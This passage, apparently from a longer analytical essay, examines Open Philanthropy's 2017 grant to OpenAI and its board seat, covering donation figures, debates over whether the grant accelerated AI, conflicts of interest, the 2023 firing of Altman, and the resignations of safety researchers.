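Both groups declined for other reasons. Oxford's philosophy faculty stopped FHI from hiring and raising money in 2020, and the institute closed in April 2024. MIRI said in late 2020 that the research it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. According to an outsider's account, *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us*, MIRI now wants to stop all research on human-level AI and expects to fail. More talented recruits might have helped MIRI's research succeed, but its staff had come to doubt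 the approach.

His prediction about recruits held up better. In 2018 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice to effective altruists, described an interview with Christiano as covering how OpenAI was developing "real solutions" to alignment. By 2024 some of its readers wanted it to stop advertising OpenAI's safety jobs. One critic argued that an employer can gradually lead a researcher to stop asking how much a project would do for safety and start asking whether it could ever be of any use.

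Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, also moved between safety and capability research as easily as Constantin had expected. Brown went on to lead the engineering of GPT-3, and both later co-founded Anthropic.

### Whether safety gained a hearing

Several commenters thought all this was worthwhile because machine-learning researchers would listen to a leading laboratory. One commenter on LessWrong, a forum where Hoffman had also posted his argument, wrote that most of these researchers regarded people who worried about superintelligence as "uneducated cranks addled by sci fi". Another, who had worked at a machine-learning start-up, said colleagues there took the problem seriously enough to debate it at lunch but thought it was far off.

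Hoffman replied that prestigious words were not research. He also said that OpenAI spread those words in a watered-down form, for instance by implying that giving everyone access to AI was a safety measure. He had a point about the difference between attention and research, but the attention has since grown enormously. Nolan reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of the leading laboratories called for tools to slow automated AI development. Altman and Amodei have both warned the UN Security Council. AP's *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) noted that people also ask what technology leaders stand to gain when they say such things.

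It is less clear that OpenAI's standing as a safety organisation persuaded anyone. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 5 per cent, the same as in 2016. Bengio says he changed his mind when ChatGPT came out, because he saw how far AI had advanced, so OpenAI persuaded him through its product rather than its standing on safety.

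### The people who left

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), Bengio asked safety-minded staff to resign. He argued that safety work inside the companies does not slow the race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He granted that insiders have far more information and resources than outsiders.

Joe Benton had already left Anthropic's safety team for METR, an independent organisation that tests how safe the companies' systems are. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, had also resigned after three and a half years, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He told NPR that the "culture is broken" (Simon, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026). Robinson objected to OpenAI's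 habit of releasing systems and fixing faults as they appear, which he said guarantees failures that get worse as the systems improve, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

OpenAI replied to Robinson that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have also denied that safety and capability inherently conflict, arguing that more powerful models usually follow their users' intentions better. This is a fair answer about ordinary use, but it does not address the restated charge, which concerns systems that people can no longer check.

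Bengio wants the leavers to join groups such as LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. LawZero began with $30 million from donors including Open Philanthropy, according to Fortune (2025). It has since received CAN$300 million from Canada and Germany, according to AFP's *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). Bengio says it now lacks time and people. According to 80,000 Hours (2026), its critics doubt that more people would be enough, because the leading models advance so fast and cost so much to match that LawZero's approach may come too late.

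Working at a leading laboratory can also prepare people for jobs elsewhere. Filan (2021) notes that Christiano ran OpenAI's language-model alignment team before he moved to the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and that he was also an associate of FHI. METR, which Benton is joining, began as a project of that centre.

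## What the $30 million grant and the board seat bought

Open Philanthropy hoped to make OpenAI safer from the inside. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, funded the March 2017 grant. Karnofsky and one other member of OpenAI's board were to oversee its work on safety and governance.

### The case for the grant

Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that general support for OpenAI was probably useful in itself, but that the case for the grant depended on the partnership. It wanted a close relationship with one of the few industry organisations that employed top researchers and explicitly aimed to build transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the whole of society. Only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly fitted that description. The foundation thought that if such AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than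 groups that worked only on reducing risk. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and press for alignment research and serious study of future policy problems.

The foundation did not share OpenAI's founding belief in spreading AI broadly. It thought that doing so might reduce the risks but might also increase them, for example if laboratories needed to keep some breakthroughs secure. OpenAI had since published statements closer to this second view, so the foundation no longer saw a clear disagreement. It planned informal yearly reviews and a deeper one before any renewal, when it would ask whether OpenAI was a significant force for reducing AI risk, or whether the foundation's involvement was tangibly moving it in that direction.

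OpenAI had originally asked for money for safety research. Open Philanthropy responded by proposing this grant, which came with a seat on OpenAI's board and no restrictions on spending, so OpenAI could spend the $30 million on capability research.

### Whether the price was too low

Hoffman had inferred from the seat's low price, 3 per cent of the pledged $1 billion, that OpenAI's real payment was Open Philanthropy's endorsement.

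A blogger who writes as Aceso Under Glass, and who disclosed that she was friends with the main link between the two organisations, asked why OpenAI would need an endorsement when it had famous founders, full funding and all the talent it wanted. She objected that Hoffman had assumed social motives without offering evidence for them. She suggested that OpenAI might have given Karnofsky the seat for nothing, but charged for it so that it could more easily refuse other organisations. Hoffman found most of this plausible and thought it fitted his own account. He was less patient with suggestions that the money paid for a secret project, because they implied that Open Philanthropy had misled the public about its reasons.

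Another reader could not think of anyone who had concluded from the grant that OpenAI must be serious about safety. Hoffman answered that he was worried about people a year later, who would see the default funder of effective altruism backing OpenAI alongside MIRI, hear no public criticism, and take this for a consensus. This part of his case is about the grant's effect, so it could be right whatever OpenAI had wanted from the deal. Open Philanthropy also expected the partnership to give safety research legitimacy by associating it with a leading laboratory, and the grant could have both effects.

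The inference from the price is easier to test. A third reader pointed out that donors had only pledged the billion dollars, so $30 million might be a much larger share of what OpenAI could spend.

### What donors had paid

Outsiders could not check this in April 2017 because OpenAI's first tax return was not yet public. ProPublica's *Openai Inc* now has the returns, which show the following donations to the nonprofit. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk used to say he put $100M in OpenAI* (2023) is the source for the grant's instalments.

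| Year | All donations | From the grant | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13.8 million | none | 0% |
| 2017 | $33.2 million | $10 million | 30% |
| 2018 | $49.9 million | $10 million | 20% |
| 2019 | $33.6 million | $10 million | 30% |
| 2016–2021 | $133.2 million | $30 million | 23% |

OpenAI (2024) gives compatible totals of less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else. Musk testified in 2026 that he contributed $38 million, according to *I did say that I would commit up to a billion dollars* (2026). Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant was almost four-fifths of that amount.

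The grant was even larger relative to OpenAI's finances in March 2017. It was more than twice what donors had given in all of 2016, and OpenAI had ended that year with net assets of $2.6 million. Had OpenAI spent the same amount in 2017 without the first $10 million or a replacement for it, it would have ended the year owing $2.9 million more than it owned. Late that year Musk withheld money during a dispute over control, and another founding donor, Reid Hoffman, covered salaries and running costs.

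These figures remove the puzzle Hoffman set out to explain, because a donor who provides nearly a quarter of an organisation's money can expect a board seat without also offering an endorsement. OpenAI may have wanted the endorsement too, but the size of the grant isn't evidence that it did.

Hoffman replied that if the grant was large compared with OpenAI's true funding, then Open Philanthropy was substantially enlarging an organisation that increased the risk from AI. Aceso Under Glass pointed out that such a grant would be a mistake whatever the price of the seat. She was right, so Hoffman's reply depends on the conclusion of his first post, which did not show that OpenAI's capability research did more harm than its safety research did good. His reply also assumes that nobody else would have provided the money.

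### Whether the money sped OpenAI up

Moskovitz addressed that question on a forum for effective altruists in March 2023, after rereading messages from 2016 and discussing them with Karnofsky. He put the chance that OpenAI would not have started without the grant at "effectively 0%". Without it, he thought, OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner, and so would have created its for-profit arm and raised money from investors before 2019. The other founding donors might also have given more. On this view the grant, if anything, kept OpenAI a nonprofit a little longer. He hoped the grant had slowed progress and doubted that it had sped it up. He was defending the grant, though TechCrunch quoted this remark as a sign that he had soured on OpenAI.

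Moskovitz also disputed that Altman had sold the seat. He said new companies normally give board seats to major investors, and that Altman had acted more like someone making a friendly invitation than someone looking to be rescued. Moskovitz is not neutral, since his foundation paid for the grant, but he knew more about the negotiations than Hoffman did.

Critics on the forum replied that without the grant OpenAI would have had less money or had to accept worse terms, though few of them thought it would never have existed. One critic compared its research to drawing balls from an urn at $1 million a draw, with a 1 per cent chance each time of a result impressive enough to attract large investors. On those invented numbers, the $103 million from other donors gives a 64 per cent chance of at least one such result, and the grant raises it to 74 per cent.

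Moskovitz thought this was a bad analogy. He said OpenAI could survive without a breakthrough worth $1 billion, as long as someone was willing to put in another $30 million at any valuation. He had been on the board of Vicarious, an AI company that raised several rounds of funding on a good story and modest results. He added that OpenAI could in theory have drawn on the founders' pledges, though Musk's behaviour in late 2017 suggests those were less dependable than they looked.

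Reid Hoffman's foundation put $50 million into the for-profit arm, according to TechCrunch, and Microsoft followed with its first $1 billion. These investments support Moskovitz, although the grant had helped pay for the work of the laboratory they funded. At its 2018 rate of spending, OpenAI would have used up $30 million in seven months, so the grant could plausibly have shifted its schedule by months but hardly by years.

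Karnofsky has written that the grant was a small fraction of OpenAI's funding and was never crucial. It was small compared with the billions that came later, but not in 2017. He agreed that running such a laboratory poses big risks to the world, and that OpenAI's releases had added to them through hype and acceleration. But in the January 2023 Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, he said he did not accept that OpenAI had been harmful overall, and he did not count the grant among his foundation's worse ones. He stressed that much of the grant's purpose had been to take part in OpenAI's early decisions.

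### Control on credit

Hoffman thought this purpose was presumptuous. He argued that a donor who picks the best of several charities claims to know better than other donors, but one who buys a say in how an organisation is run claims to know better than the people running it. He thought Open Philanthropy had no record of results to support that claim. He asked why, if Karnofsky's judgement was so good, the foundation wanted control only at OpenAI. He also asked why it had not bought the seat for Yudkowsky, Bostrom or Stuart Russell, a computer science professor who had written about the risks. He did credit Karnofsky with listening to all three.

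"Control" overstates what the foundation got. The tax return for 2017 lists five directors, so Karnofsky could ask questions and object but could not decide anything alone. The foundation also expected to learn about AI research from the partnership, and it didn't need to claim superior judgement to do that. Hoffman's point about the missing track record is stronger. The foundation's own tests for renewal would have been a good way to start building a track record.

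In 2023 a forum reader asked how Open Philanthropy had used its influence, and nobody pointed to a published review. Moskovitz said that Karnofsky had kept safety and governance on the agenda and encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them, but that influence on a board is hard to prove. Another reader recalled an Open Philanthropy employee saying that the seat had led to good changes but that a confidentiality agreement kept her from describing them. Karnofsky says he is under similar obligations. Donations to OpenAI fell to $2.7 million in 2020, so Open Philanthropy did not renew its grant on the original scale. The benefits may have been real, but outsiders have to take them on trust, as Hoffman had complained.

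### The family ties

Open Philanthropy disclosed that two of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Constantin accused the foundation of nepotism, but Hoffman thought it natural for people with the same values to become close. The relationships would not have worried him if the case for the grant had been clear, but he did not find it clear.

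His remark about shared values is a reasonable answer to Constantin. Few people took the risks of advanced AI seriously in 2017, and many of them lived around San Francisco, so a funder that ruled out its friends would have had few candidates left. Disclosure helps too, but it did not remove the conflict. Open Philanthropy wrote that it had identified OpenAI and DeepMind as the best candidates largely on the views of its technical advisers, and OpenAI was paying two of those advisers. Open Philanthropy did not mention anyone stepping aside when it described how it reached its decision.

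### What became of the seat

Karnofsky stayed on the board until 2021, after the grant had ended. By then he had married Daniela Amodei, who had left OpenAI to help found Anthropic, and he cited the potential conflict of interest when he stepped down. Helen Toner, a policy researcher who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year. Forum writers often treat her as his successor, and some suspect he recommended her.

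But Open Philanthropy does not appear to have formally held a board seat. When it announced the grant, it wrote only that Karnofsky would join the board, and it claimed no right to name his successor. He later described the arrangement as a seat for a few years. After he left, the foundation's influence depended on whom the other directors chose.

On 17 November 2023 Toner, Ilya Sutskever, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo dismissed Altman as chief executive. They said he had not been consistently candid with them but gave no examples, even to most of OpenAI's staff. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and Altman was back within five days. Of the four directors, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

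Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, reports that Toner later said Altman had withheld information from the board for years, and that its members learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. She also said he had lied to other directors to push her off the board after she co-wrote a paper that praised Anthropic's approach to safety above OpenAI's. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the firing and concluded that the directors had acted within their powers but without a full inquiry, and that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

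If Toner's account is right, a board seat gave its holder much less information than Open Philanthropy had hoped. The crisis also showed that four directors could legally dismiss the chief executive but could not uphold the decision once the staff and the main investor opposed it. Toner and McCauley concluded in *The Economist* that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit. Their replacements came mostly from business and government, and none had close ties to effective altruism. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

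In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, took a stake of about 26 per cent and kept formal control through its right to appoint the company's directors. *Is OpenAI's new foundation a $180 billion distraction?* values the foundation at about $180 billion and lists two jobs for it, giving money to charity and guiding the company, especially on safety and security. But when the change took effect, nearly everyone on the foundation's board also sat on the company's, which makes it less likely that one would overrule the other. Christiano's later appointment to the foundation's board did put an alignment researcher back among OpenAI's overseers.

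### Later verdicts on the grant

In July 2023 one forum writer said the grant was quite likely the best Open Philanthropy had ever made. He thought that making OpenAI 5 per cent more focused on alignment would be well worth speeding up the AI race by 0.001 per cent. A sceptic guessed that even a 0.1 per cent speed-up might do more harm than the extra focus did good, but he said he was very unsure, and nobody had measured either effect.

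The same defender thought people mattered much more than money. He guessed that staff with roots in effective altruism had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years, though most of them would have worked at OpenAI without the grant. If the grant's implicit endorsement accounted for even a tenth of that effect, the endorsement brought it forward by three weeks to four months. His guess makes Hoffman's worry about legitimacy more serious than the worry about cash, although the defender thought having these people there was probably good on balance.

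On 18 November 2023, the day after Altman's dismissal, another forum writer still thought the grant was a good bet. He feared that Altman would start a less careful lab, or would return and remove the safety-minded directors. The latter happened within days.

By 2024 some critics wanted everyone involved in the grant kept away from decisions about AI safety. They argued that a company with so much to gain was always likely to put safety second, and that $30 million could have funded an organisation the size of MIRI for about ten years. Defenders replied that a bad outcome does not prove a bad decision. Prediction markets had given Altman a real chance of not returning, and if he hadn't, they said, the critics would probably be praising the foundation's foresight. One commenter thought $30 million was still a reasonable price for a board seat at what became the leading AI company, but that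 it was a mistake to lose the seat without much of a fight. Another argument in the debate, that discouraging blame also hides what went wrong, came from a participant who cited an essay by Hoffman.

Another writer proposed a theory very close to Hoffman's original one, in which Altman gave effective altruists a board seat while OpenAI was small and their public opposition could have hurt it, then pushed them out once ChatGPT had made the company famous and it no longer needed their approval. The order of events fits, and the argument about endorsement no longer depends on a mistaken price. But Altman was not yet chief executive in 2017, Open Philanthropy had proposed the terms of the grant, and in 2023 the directors moved against him first. Even if he was trying to remove Toner then, as she says, that is little evidence of why OpenAI accepted Karnofsky six years earlier.
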